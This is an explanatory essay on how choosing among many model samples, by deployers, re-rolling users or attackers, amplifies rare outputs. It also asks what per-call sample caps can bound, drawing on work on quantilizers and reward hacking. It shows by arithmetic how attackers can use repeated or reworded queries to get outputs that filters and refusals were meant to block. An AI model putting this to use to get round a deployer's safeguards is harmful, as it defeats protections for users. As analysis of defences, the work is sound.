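# Repeated querying and what a deployer's cap on samples can bound

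## How choosing among samples changes what a model delivers

For each prompt, a language model gives every possible output some probability, and each run draws one output at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore yield a good answer, a dull one or a harmful one on successive tries. Companies often draw several outputs, score them and return the one that scores highest. People outside the company can do much the same by asking again and keeping the answer they like. Both practices make some outputs much more likely to reach a reader than they would be in a single draw. To reduce this effect, a company can limit how many outputs its own system compares, but researchers disagree about how much such a limit achieves when other people then choose among the outputs the system returns.

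A deployer, the company that runs an assistant and offers it to the public, might draw four outputs for every request and return the one its scoring model ranks highest. If a user presses "regenerate" until they have 25 wedding speeches and keeps one, that speech has been selected from 100 outputs, even though the deployer's system never compared more than four at once.

Each of those 100 is a *sample*, one output drawn at random from the model for a given prompt. The *base distribution* is the model's probability of producing each output before any selection. A *selector* is a person or system that keeps one output and discards the rest. The wedding speech passes through two selectors, the deployer's ranking system and then the user. The deployer uses *best-of-n*, which means drawing n samples and keeping the one that scores highest; here n is 4. A *call* is one request to the assistant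 and its answer, and the *per-call cap* is the deployer's limit on how many samples its system draws and compares within one call. The user does *downstream selection*, choosing among returned outputs after the call has ended and outside the deployer's system.

If the user ranked speeches exactly as the scoring model does, the speech they kept would be the best of all 100. In practice the two rankings will differ somewhat, and the user will be choosing from 25 speeches that each beat three others by the scoring model's ranking rather than the user's own.

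### Selectors outside the call

The mildest case of choosing among samples is a user who re-rolls. They read each answer as it arrives, judge it by eye and usually stop at the first acceptable one. They soon lose patience and can no longer remember how the ninth version compared with the second.

*Orchestration code* is software that calls a model many times and decides which outputs to use. A programming tool might request 25 versions of a function, run each against a set of tests and keep one that passes. The tests serve as a *verifier*, which is any test, program, model or person that accepts or rejects an output. Writing orchestration code that makes 2,500 calls is as easy as writing code that makes 25.

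An attacker wants an output that the deployer has tried to prevent, and often needs it only once. Each call made to get a particular result is an *attempt*, and 24 refusals matter little to an attacker if the next attempt succeeds. Attackers also reword their requests and use earlier answers to decide what to ask next, a practice called *adaptive querying*. Rewording complicates the arithmetic below, because each new prompt has its own base distribution.

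### Measuring how much selection has happened

The simplest measure is the *density ratio*, which is how many times more likely an output is after selection than under the base distribution. When a selector chooses among n samples, this ratio is at most n. If the model produces a given output with probability p, the selector can choose it only if it appears at least once among the n samples, and the probability of that is at most n times p. This holds however the selector chooses, even if the selector is incompetent or malicious. If one sample in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, a choice among four samples delivers the error at most four times in 10,000, and a choice among 100 delivers it at most once in 100.

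Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, and most outputs fall well short of that factor. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives the full distribution of best-of-n outputs. Let F be the probability that a random sample scores no higher than a given output, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. When no two outputs share a score, best-of-n returns that output with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. If the output is rare under the base distribution, this is roughly n·Fⁿ⁻¹ times its base probability. A rare output with a median score (F = ½) becomes half as likely under best-of-4 and practically vanishes under best-of-100. Only rare outputs near the very top of the ranking gain the full factor of n.

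Researchers often express the ceiling in *bits*, as log₂ n. Each doubling of n adds one bit, so the ceiling is 2 bits for a choice among four samples and about 6.6 bits for a choice among 100.

A third measure, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, averages over the outputs that selection actually delivers. Take the natural logarithm of each delivered output's density ratio and average; the result is in *nats*, one nat being about 1.44 bits. For best-of-n the standard formula is

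KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the base distribution can be derived by replacing each sample's score with its rank u, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across samples from the base distribution. The winning rank then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln u under that density is −1/n, so the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which is the KL divergence, is ln n − (n−1)/n.

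For several years, researchers treated this formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues list six papers that did so, the earliest from 2020, and prove that it is only an upper bound. The derivation relies on the unstated assumption that the n samples are all different. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With four samples, the true divergence is 0.46 nats, but the formula gives 0.64. With 100 samples, the better output is almost certain to be selected, so the true divergence levels off at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.62.

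For long answers the correction hardly matters, because the same output rarely appears twice. If no single output has a probability above δ, the error in the formula is at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is about 0.02 nats when δ is one in a million and n is 100. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", the researchers found the formula loose at around 20 samples. The formula never underestimates how far selection has moved the output, so it can be used as an upper bound.

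| Measure | n = 4 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible density ratio | 4 | 100 |
| The same in bits (log₂ n) | 2 | 6.64 |
| Upper bound on KL divergence | 0.64 nats | 3.62 nats |
| Upper bound on win rate against one fresh sample | 80% | 99% |

The win rate in the last row is the chance that the selected output outscores one new sample from the same model, with ties counted as half. It is at most n/(n+1), because the best of the n + 1 samples (the selector's n and the new one) is equally likely to be any of them. Going from 4 samples to 100 raises this bound by only about 19 percentage points, while the largest possible boost to a rare output grows 25-fold.

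For someone worried about rare harms, the density ratio is a better guide than KL divergence. A KL bound of 0.64 nats means that the delivered outputs are, in geometric average, at most 1.9 times more likely than before selection, but a particular rare output may be four times more likely.

A user may instead keep drawing answers until one scores at or above a threshold, a procedure Beirami and colleagues analyse under the name *rewind-and-repeat*. If a fraction w of answers clears the threshold, the expected number of draws is 1/w, the density ratio of every acceptable answer is exactly 1/w, and the KL divergence is ln(1/w). A user who would accept one returned speech in 25 draws 25 times on average and selects by 3.2 nats, measured against the speeches the assistant normally returns. A user who always read exactly 25 and took the best would select by at most 2.3 nats. With rewind-and-repeat,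 the amount of selection depends on how choosy the user is, not on a number of samples fixed in advance.

The figure in the table's second column is calculated as if a single selector had compared all 100 samples at once. Defenders and critics of the per-call cap disagree about whether that figure should apply to 25 separate calls of four samples each.

### Why anyone would limit selection

More samples would never hurt if the score measured exactly what people want, but deployers rarely have such a score. They use a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which outputs people would prefer, and its predictions contain errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect of these errors to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. The top score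 among 100 candidates reflects both the quality of the answer and the reward model's overestimate of it, and as n grows the overestimate can come to dominate. This is usually called *reward hacking*.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on problems with checkable answers. They drew up to 512 samples per problem from a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and used a reward model to choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Their explanation is that a reward model is reliable on text like its training data, but drawing more samples produces more unusual outputs, some of which score well because of formatting or other surface features that have little to do with correctness.

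Khalaf and colleagues prove, under fairly mild conditions, that as n grows the true quality of best-of-n either rises steadily, falls steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, so decline is not inevitable. The pattern depends on how the score behaves among the highest-scoring responses, and small flaws there are enough to change it. In one of their experiments, the score was perfect except among the top 5% of 60,000 responses, where they made higher scores correspond to lower true quality. With about 50 samples or more, a gentler selection rule delivered about 10% more true quality than best-of-n.

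Safety filters can make matters worse as well as better. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a common arrangement in which a filter discards outputs that look unsafe and a reward model ranks the rest. If an unsafe output passes the filter and scores highest, the system returns it. Suppose that 1% of samples both pass the filter wrongly and outscore every safe candidate. By their formula, the probability of returning an unsafe output is about 4% at four samples, 63% at 100 and 99% at 500. A filter with a very low average error rate may therefore offer little protection when many samples are drawn, if the unsafe outputs it misses score highly.

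The effect was smaller in their experiment with real models. On 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful text, with 256 responses to each, the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% at one sample to 13.4% at 256 when one reward model ranked the responses. With a different reward model but the same responses and filter, the share fell to 6.8%. Selecting from more samples therefore made the system safer or less safe depending on the ranker. The case for a cap is that a deployer seldom knows in advance which kind of ranker it has, and knows even less about how a stranger downstream will select among responses.

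Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave this worry its classic formal treatment in 2015. Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, a system that ranks possible actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution. An ordinary optimiser would take the single best action. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, states that a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. In general, the factor is 1/q. The bound holds even if the cost is entirely hidden from the system's designers, provided it is never negative. This is because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so no action's contribution to the expected cost can grow by more than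 that factor. Taylor also showed that quantilizing achieves the most estimated value of any strategy that keeps to this limit on cost. The same reasoning applies to best-of-n, which never raises any output's probability by more than a factor of n, so its expected hidden cost is at most n times that of the base distribution.

The guarantee is relative, so its value depends on how good the base distribution is. A fourfold increase in risk is trivial if a single sample has a one-in-a-billion chance of serious harm, but alarming if the chance is one in 50. Wachi and colleagues similarly find that keeping selection close to a filtered distribution limits how far errors are amplified but does not remove the errors that the filter admitted. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that increasing the strength of a quantilizer seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until a failure that may come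 suddenly. A deployer who raises n from 4 to 8 and sees happier users has therefore learned little about the rare outputs whose probability may have doubled.

Limiting selection also has drawbacks. Yu and colleagues object that methods which keep selection close to the base distribution penalise all unusual outputs alike, including those that are unusual because they are better. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) likewise notes that its own variant of best-of-n, which eliminates reward hacking in theory, may be too conservative in practice.

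### Per-call caps, rate limits and spending limits

A per-call cap applies to each call separately. It is easily confused with two more familiar restrictions. A *rate limit* restricts how many calls an account may make, or how much text it may process, in a given period. A *spending limit* restricts how much an account may spend, typically over a month. Both are *caller-level limits*, meaning limits or penalties that apply to an account, organisation or person across many calls.

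A deployer can therefore set these restrictions independently, for example by comparing 1,000 samples in each call and allowing one call a day, or by drawing a single sample per call and allowing unlimited calls. With a cap of four and a rate limit of ten calls a minute, the user with the wedding speech finishes all 25 calls in about three minutes, and a program left running for eight hours collects 4,800 winners chosen from 19,200 samples. A spending limit would eventually stop that program, but a hundred samples cost the same whether they go towards one speech or 25 unrelated questions. The rate limit and the spending limit bound the total number of samples an account can obtain in a period, but not how many of them go towards a single result.

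## The case that a cap on each call still bounds the total

A per-call cap leaves users free to call again, but they can only keep an output that some call returned. The cap limits how likely each call is to return any particular kind of output, so the cap and the number of calls together bound how likely users are to end up with that kind.

Researchers have published the mathematical parts of this argument. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derive how much best-of-n can raise an output's probability and what happens when one round of selection follows another. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) lists sample caps among the defences against reward hacking by selection. No author has proposed, as a policy, that a deployer should cap each call to limit what outsiders can achieve with many calls. That conclusion is an inference from these results and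 from the work on quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution.

### From one call to many

For a fixed prompt, let p be the probability that a single sample is of a given type, such as code that works but contains a certain security flaw. The bound then follows in two steps.

1. A call draws n samples and returns one of them. Choosing among n samples makes an output at most n times as likely, so the call returns flawed code with probability at most np.
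2. A user makes m calls and keeps one output. They can keep flawed code only if at least one call returned it. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so the user keeps flawed code with probability at most m times np, or mnp.

Neither step depends on how the deployer's ranking system or the user chooses, so the bound holds even for a user looking for the flaw. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proves a bound of the same form for copied text. If no output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under their model as under a model that never saw a certain book, the set of outputs resembling that book is also at most 2ᵏ times as likely. Their proof adds up the probabilities of the outputs in the set.

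Suppose p is one in a million and the cap is four. A user who makes 25 calls ends up with flawed code with probability at most 1 in 10,000. The bound reaches 1, and so no longer rules anything out, at 250,000 calls, which would take about 17 days at ten calls a minute. For a user who stops at the first output they like, m can be the average number of calls they make.

A deployer can apply the same reasoning to all of its traffic. If p averages one in a million across the prompts people send and each call returns at most four samples, a billion calls return at most 4,000 flawed outputs on average. With one sample per call, the average would be 1,000. Users cannot raise that count by choosing among outputs, because they choose only from what the calls have already returned. The deployer can calculate this bound without knowing which calls served the same person.

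### Two selectors in a row

If the deployer returns the best of n samples on each call and the user keeps the best of m calls, the result is exactly best-of-mn, provided both rank outputs the same way. Let F be the probability that one sample scores no higher than a given level. The best of n samples scores no higher than that level only if all n do, which has probability Fⁿ. For the best of m calls, the probability is (Fⁿ)ᵐ, or Fᵐⁿ, the same as for the best of mn samples drawn at once. Sessa and colleagues use a special case of this when they train a model to imitate its own best-of-2 outputs and then repeat the process on the improved model. Ten ideal rounds would equal best-of-1,024.

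If the two rankings differ, mn is still an upper bound, but the true figure can be far lower. A ranking system whose order is unrelated to the flaw returns flawed code with probability p, the same as a single random sample. One that always ranks flawed code last returns it only when all n samples are flawed, which has probability pⁿ.

| How the deployer ranks flawed code | Chance that one call returns it | Chance that at least one of 25 calls returns it |
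|---|---|---|
| Always first | about 4 in a million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| No preference | 1 in a million | about 1 in 40,000 |
| Always last | 1 in 10²⁴ | about 1 in 4 × 10²² |

The bottom row is an argument against a low cap, because a deployer whose ranking system reliably detected the flaw would do better to draw more samples. The cap guards against flaws that the ranking system misses or rewards, such as the unsafe outputs that Wachi and colleagues describe, which pass a filter and then score highest.

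Bounds based on KL divergence become useless much sooner than mnp does. Wahi considers a score whose error can vary over a range of width M, and shows that selection with a KL divergence of d changes the average error by at most M√(d/2). Beirami and colleagues' formula for d puts this limit at 0.56M for four samples. The limit reaches M, the most the average error could change under any selection, at about 20 samples. A user whose ranking matches the deployer's reaches that limit with five calls of four samples each, whereas mnp still gives a meaningful limit on a one-in-a-million flaw after 100,000 calls.

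### What further selection costs the caller

Selection is limited to log₂ n + log₂ m bits, where n is the number of samples per call and m is the number of calls. A cap of four samples fixes the first term at 2 bits, and the caller can add another bit only by doubling the number of calls. At one cent per call, 25 calls cost 25 cents and add at most 4.6 bits. Ten more bits require 25,600 calls and $256, and another ten require about 26 million calls and $262,000. If the deployer compared 1,000 samples within each call and charged the same price, the caller would get almost 10 bits for a cent.

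This is the strongest claim the argument supports. The cap does not stop anyone from selecting more heavily, but the caller has to spend more calls, money and time on each further doubling. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post about building quantilizers by sampling repeatedly from a language model, treats the same arithmetic as a drawback. It concludes that the method probably cannot compete with training a bigger model for longer, because it gains few bits for the number of samples it needs. That inefficiency is a problem for a developer who wants a more capable system, but it helps a deployer when an attacker is paying for the samples.

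But counting in bits makes the obstacle look larger than it is. Someone who wants one particular rare output cares about the probability of getting it, and while that probability is small, it rises in proportion to the number of calls. If each call succeeds with probability at most np, the average number of calls needed is at least 1/(np). In the example, that is 250,000 calls, or $2,500. Lowering the cap from four to one would raise the minimum average to a million calls, or $10,000. Either price would deter a casual user but not an attacker who expects to earn $100,000 from the flaw.

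### How far to trust the base distribution

All of these figures depend on p, and one in a million may be far too optimistic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports tests of several models on 313 harmful requests, without special wording to get around refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered each request once by always choosing the most likely next piece of text, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For many of these requests, p was probably around one in 10,000 or higher. At one in 10,000, the bound for 25 calls under a cap of four is 1 in 100, and it reaches 1 after 2,500 calls, which take a little over four hours at ten calls a minute.

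*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that nobody can in general compute p exactly, because the number of possible outputs is the size of the model's vocabulary raised to the power of the output's length. Testing can only bound p. To be 99% confident that p is below one in a million for a single prompt, a deployer would need about 4.6 million samples with no harmful outputs, and a judge that never missed a harmful output.

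Even a base distribution with an acceptable average may not be safe to select from. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilizing gives the best guarantee. In Carey's model, the true value of an action is its visible score plus a hidden part, which can be positive or negative. The designer knows only that under the trusted distribution the hidden part averages no worse than −k. The best strategy then depends on how extreme the hidden part can be:

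- If actions can be much worse than they look but not much better, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. When the hidden part is never positive, choosing from the top fraction q has an expected true value of at least the expected score minus k/q.
- If actions can be much better than they look but only somewhat worse, the best guarantee comes either from always taking the top-scoring action or from imitating the trusted distribution.
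- If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

For a deployer, imitation means returning a single sample, and always taking the top-scoring action corresponds to drawing samples without limit. A moderate cap makes most sense under the first condition, which flawed code seems to meet. Hidden benefits matter because they can cancel out hidden harms in the average. Suppose one output in 1,000 does 1,000 units of hidden harm and another one in 1,000 does 1,000 units of hidden good, so the average net hidden harm under the base distribution is zero. If selection makes the harmful output four times as likely and never picks the beneficial one, the average rises to 4, which is more than any multiple of the base average.

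Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games in which the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In all three, quantilizers outperformed agents trained to maximise the score. In Hopper, a one-legged robot task, a quantilizer using the top 1% of human demonstrations also did much better than plain imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although Video Pinball was the only one of the three that met the condition for the theorem's guarantee. The quantilizers in all three tasks learned from a limited set of demonstrations and only approximated an ideal quantilizer, so the theorem did not strictly cover them.

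The bound also assumes a fixed prompt, since rewording the request changes p. In a short online note, Carey argues that a language model answering a prompt is already a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a person would write that prompt. If that probability is one in a billion, the guarantee allows up to a billion times as much harm as ordinary human text would cause, even when the deployer draws only one sample.

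### Harms that do not add up

So far the user has kept only one output, but users often keep several, and then the guarantee depends on how the harms combine. If someone asks 25 unrelated questions and each answer does separate harm, the harms add up, and the expected total is at most four times what a single sample per question would have caused.

Suppose a programmer uses three functions from three separate calls, and the program fails dangerously only if all three share a quirk found in one sample in 100. Under the base distribution, this happens one time in a million. If the deployer's ranking system favours the quirk, each call becomes almost four times as likely to return it. The combination then becomes about 60 times as likely, with a probability of roughly 1 in 16,000. Under the formula for keeping one output from three calls, the increase could have been at most a factor of 12.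 With ten functions and a rarer quirk, the factor could approach 4¹⁰, about a million, without any call exceeding its cap.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that the same failure can occur in copyright protection. It examines the limit proposed by Vyas and colleagues, which applies to each prompt separately. A model can respect this limit while a user recovers its training data word for word through a fixed series of prompts, gaining k bits from each answer. With k = 2, the limit allows any answer to be up to four times as likely as under a model that never saw the text. Such a model would guess two bits correctly one time in four, so the limit allows a model trained on the text to get them right every time. After 4,000 answers, the user has 8,000 bits, enough for about 1,000 characters of text, although no single answer came close to being a copy.

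The same problem arises with quantilizers. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when decisions are repeated. A partial remedy is to assume *cost independence*, meaning that each situation has its own hidden penalty, whatever happened earlier, and the total cost is the sum of these penalties. Selection can then multiply the expected cost by at most the largest ratio, across situations, of how often the selected behaviour reaches a situation to how often the base behaviour does. For unrelated questions under a cap of four samples per call, this ratio is at most four.

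Cost independence rules out harms that exist only in a combination of otherwise harmless outputs, but selection can still compound along a chain of calls. When a program feeds each answer into its next request, it may reach some situations only after a run of favoured answers. The ratio for those situations can be 16 after two calls and 64 after three. The guarantee is therefore weaker for orchestration code that builds one result out of many calls than for people who ask separate questions.

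### The number of calls

Even where all these assumptions hold, the deployer chooses only n, while the user chooses m, and both multiply p. If the deployer lowers its cap from four to one, the bound for 25 calls falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40,000, but a user who makes 100 calls brings it back to 1 in 10,000. Wahi makes a similar point about systems that revise their own prompts in small steps: "A per-iteration limit is not a cumulative limit". To promise any particular figure for one user's final choice, a deployer would also need to limit m.

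## The case that selection after the call makes the cap irrelevant

Critics of the cap can point out that the caller controls m in the bound mnp. They can add that callers seldom repeat one fixed prompt, that a few bits of selection per call may add up to many bits over many calls, and that people combine parts of different answers as well as choosing among them.

### Equal selection with one sample per call

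Under the strictest possible cap, n = 1, the deployer's system returns the model's only output without comparing it to anything. A caller who sends the same prompt 100 times gets 100 independent samples, and keeping the best one is exactly best-of-100 under the caller's own ranking. A deployer who set the cap at 100 and used the same ranking would deliver the same result in one call.

The deep learning theory textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats repeated sampling the same way. If each sample solves a problem with probability p, at least one of K independent samples solves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, whether the samples come from one call or from K.

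The strict cap even gives the caller more control over selection. When a deployer returns the best of 100 outputs, it chooses using its reward model, and the caller never sees the other 99. A caller who makes 100 single-sample calls sees every output and can apply any test to them.

The best reply is that selection is now the caller's job instead of the deployer's. The caller must pay for every call and judge 100 answers, which at three minutes per wedding speech takes five hours of reading. The textbook's formula also assumes a selector who never overlooks a correct answer, and real callers vary widely in how well they judge. These burdens will stop most people who re-roll by eye, but they make little difference when a program has a quick and reliable test. The cap also keeps its full effect for the many users who never ask twice, since with n = 1 they receive the base distribution whatever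 other callers do.

### Blind resampling and guided search

A caller who rewords the request changes p with every call. Let pᵢ be the probability that one sample has the wanted property under the i-th prompt. The probability that the caller obtains such an output is at most n(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ), using the average value of the sum if later prompts depend on earlier answers. If p* is the highest probability under any prompt available to the caller, this bound can be as large as mnp*. A deployer who wants a guarantee therefore has to account for p*, which may be far above the p of an ordinary request.

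Suppose a chess player wants a puzzle with a bishop sacrifice, a castled black king and a solution exactly four moves long, and each feature appears in one puzzle in ten, independently of the others. If each call returns one sample, a player who keeps asking for "a chess puzzle" needs 1,000 calls on average. The player could instead ask until a puzzle has the sacrifice, then ask for variations that keep it until one also has the castled king, and then do the same for the length. If the model reliably keeps the requested features, each stage takes ten calls on average, so the whole search takes about 30.

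| Request | Chance that one answer has all three features | Calls | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any puzzle | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Keep the sacrifice | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Keep the sacrifice and the castled king | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 |

Thirty repetitions of the first request would give a bound of 0.03. The staged search brings it to 1.11, which rules nothing out.

Chess puzzle generators show how much a good request can achieve and where it falls short. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, trained a small model that accepts tactical themes, part of a position or the best move as instructions. Among its positions with a single clear solution, 84% matched the requested themes, but the model did poorly on themes that are rare in its training data, such as promoting a pawn to something other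 than a queen. Only 0.41% of its positions also had a solution surprising enough to count as a full puzzle, and the player cannot request surprise. At that rate, one puzzle takes about 240 draws. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, raised the share of surprising puzzles from 0.22% to 2.5%, but did so by training their model further, which changes the base distribution.

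Guided search has also beaten blind resampling in direct comparisons. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) asked models to write programs for mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can score. Their method keeps the best program so far and asks the model to edit it, while the blind version always starts from the original program. With equal numbers of outputs, guided search did better at packing 26 circles into a square, where it set a record among published methods after 14 rounds of 512 outputs. The two methods did not differ significantly on a problem about sums and differences of sets.

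In *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026), editing the best version so far gave accuracy 24 percentage points higher than returning to the starting version each time, with at most 12 evaluations per run. Most tasks had hidden rules that a model could learn only from feedback on its failures. Runs that returned to the starting version received feedback too, so the gain came from building on earlier successes. Yang and Shi acknowledge that hiding the rules favours methods that accumulate them.

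A defender of the cap can answer that guided attempts cost more. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares independent sampling with evolutionary search, in which a model repeatedly edits its best programs. It measures cost in tokens, the fragments of text by which providers usually charge. Each guided proposal used about six times as many tokens as a fresh sample, mainly because the prompt had to include earlier programs. When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolutionary search led by 5% or less on 11 of 15 pairings of task and method, narrowly lost one, and led by 23–28% on the other three, all on a single geometry problem. It was still improving when the comparison stopped, so a longer run would probably have widened its lead.

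In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) had small models criticise and rewrite their own answers to mathematics questions, with no outside information about which answers were right. This did worse than using the same number of tokens to draw more samples and take the most common answer. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower when it revised its own answers. Together with Yang and Shi's results, this suggests that adaptive querying helps when the caller can give the model information it does not already have, such as which tests failed.

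None of these experiments measures p*, since nobody can try every prompt. Researchers who apply control theory to language models study a related object, the *reachable set*, which is the set of outputs that some permitted series of prompts can produce. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes a theorem about self-attention, the mechanism these models use to relate parts of a text to each other. The theorem identifies outputs that no prompt of a given length can produce, and it rules out fewer outputs as prompts get longer. *GenCtrl* (2026) shows how to estimate reachable sets by sampling, with statistical guarantees.

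*Controllable AI* (2026) reports one such estimate for Gemma3-4B, a small open model, which received turn-by-turn corrections about how formal its text should be. After five turns, the levels of formality attainable from at least 90% of starting conversations covered barely half the range. This is somewhat reassuring for a deployer, because it shows that steering can stall. But a caller may also choose the starting conversation, and needs only one that works. If p* is one half, two calls of one sample each bring the bound to 1, and no cap on samples per call can lower it.

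### Selection as bits of output

A cap of four samples allows 2 bits of selection, which is also the length of a message stating which sample won, so selection resembles sending a short message. A critic of quantilizers, writing on an online forum for AI safety research, claimed more generally that a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 2⁻ᵇ of strategies performs about as well, for any goal, as a perfect optimiser that can output only b bits. The comparison allows a fixed number of extra bits, c, which does not grow with b.

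The proof assumes an encoding in which a strategy that takes b bits to describe makes up roughly one in 2ᵇ of all random strategies. This holds if, for example, coin tosses supply the bits and the system ignores everything after the first complete instruction, because then only the first b tosses have to match the instruction.

1. Take the best strategy that fits in b bits. By the assumption, it makes up at least 2⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾ of the random strategies, so the top 2⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾ contains nothing worse. A quantilizer that picks from that top fraction does at least as well as the b-bit optimiser.
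2. Take a short program that generates a fixed list of random-looking strategies. About one entry in every 2ᵇ belongs to the top 2⁻ᵇ, and a list of 8 × 2ᵇ entries has only about a 0.03% chance of containing none. The optimiser can output the program together with the number of the first such entry, which takes b + 3 bits plus the fixed length of the program. That entry is as good, on average, as the quantilizer's random pick, and the optimiser will choose something else only if it is better.

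The critic concluded that quantilizers are a failure, because MIRI researchers had already considered making an AI safe by restricting its inputs and outputs and had mostly found the idea unsatisfactory.

That argument concerns a single choice, and extending it to repeated calls is an inference. Under a cap of four samples per call, a caller who keeps one answer out of 100 calls chooses among at most 400 samples, which amounts to at most 8.6 bits of selection. If the caller uses all 100 answers together, selection could contribute up to 200 bits, 2 from each call. The user in Cohen's copyright proof recovers a text in a similar way, a few bits at a time.

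Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) raise the same concern in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* about *Oracles*, AI systems that can only answer questions. One of their designs restricts an Oracle to a list of short answers that people believe are harmless. They warn that two answers from the list may still be dangerous together. If 5 bits is the longest message anyone trusts, asking two Oracles for 5 bits each produces a 10-bit message that nobody has shown to be safe.

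The constant c makes the equivalence largely useless for a cap of four. If c is 20 bits, the two systems match only to within a factor of about a million in the fraction selected, which is far too loose to judge a choice among four. The bits also add up to a message only if they are selected with a common aim. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that their Oracle seek reward only for its next answer, and that people settle that reward before they ask the next question. Scoring every answer separately with a reward model does not supply an aim that spans calls. The caller may well have one, so the inference is strongest for orchestration code that picks each of 100 answers to suit a single result.

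Defenders of limited output can also use the equivalence. Under the encoding assumption, any b-bit strategy has a base probability of at least 2⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾, so its hidden cost is at most 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ times the base average. Apart from the constant, this is the guarantee MIRI reported for quantilizers. Limited output is then a real safeguard as long as b stays small and the base distribution is benign.

### Combining parts of several answers

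Callers can also combine parts of several outputs into one that no call returned. Suppose that one returned wedding speech in five has a good opening, one in five a good anecdote and one in five a good toast, all independently. Among 25 speeches, the chance that at least one is good throughout is about 18%. The chance that a good opening, a good anecdote and a good toast each appear somewhere among the 25 is about 99%. A user who can recognize the good parts and join them will nearly always get a good speech, and the arithmetic for selecting a single output does not cover this.

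Models can also combine the answers. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) distinguishes selection, which can at best return the best sample, from synthesis, in which a model reads several answers and writes a new one. With eight earlier answers, synthesis scored 0.85, compared with 0.81 for a majority vote. It was sometimes right even when all the earlier answers were wrong. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats synthesis many times, merging random subsets of answers into new answers and then merging those.

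*Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (2025) bases its mathematical analysis of such procedures on the assumption that better earlier answers lead to better new ones. Worse earlier answers also seem to lead to worse new ones, since they can mislead the model. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) reports a small experiment on problems where every earlier answer was wrong. A model that read those answers solved 15.5% of the problems, while one that started afresh solved 27.7%.

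If the deployer's own model combines the earlier answers, the result is one more sample, drawn under a prompt that contains those answers, so the bound that sums over prompts still applies. No such bound applies when the answers are combined by a person or by a model outside any deployer's control. The finished text may then be one that the deployer's model would almost never write.

Even when the caller combines pieces, if the finished work needs a particular rare piece that only the deployer's model can provide, some call must return it. For a fixed prompt, the chance of that is still at most mnp. The cap does little to limit the caller when every piece is common and only the whole is rare, as in the example of the speeches, where one sample per call was enough to make success almost certain.

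## Two proposed replacements: limiting the caller, and lowering the chance of harm per attempt

The bound mnp has three factors, and a per-call cap controls only n. AI companies already use caller-level limits to restrict m, and they train and filter their models to lower p. They did not design these measures as substitutes for a cap on samples, but anyone who finds the cap too easy to get around can use them instead.

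Companies use both approaches. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the company's first to reach a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists the layers of protection against such misuse: training the model to refuse, running *classifiers* (models that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless), and searching past activity for threats to disrupt. The first two lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the third targets the people making the attempts.

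### Quotas, bans and identity checks

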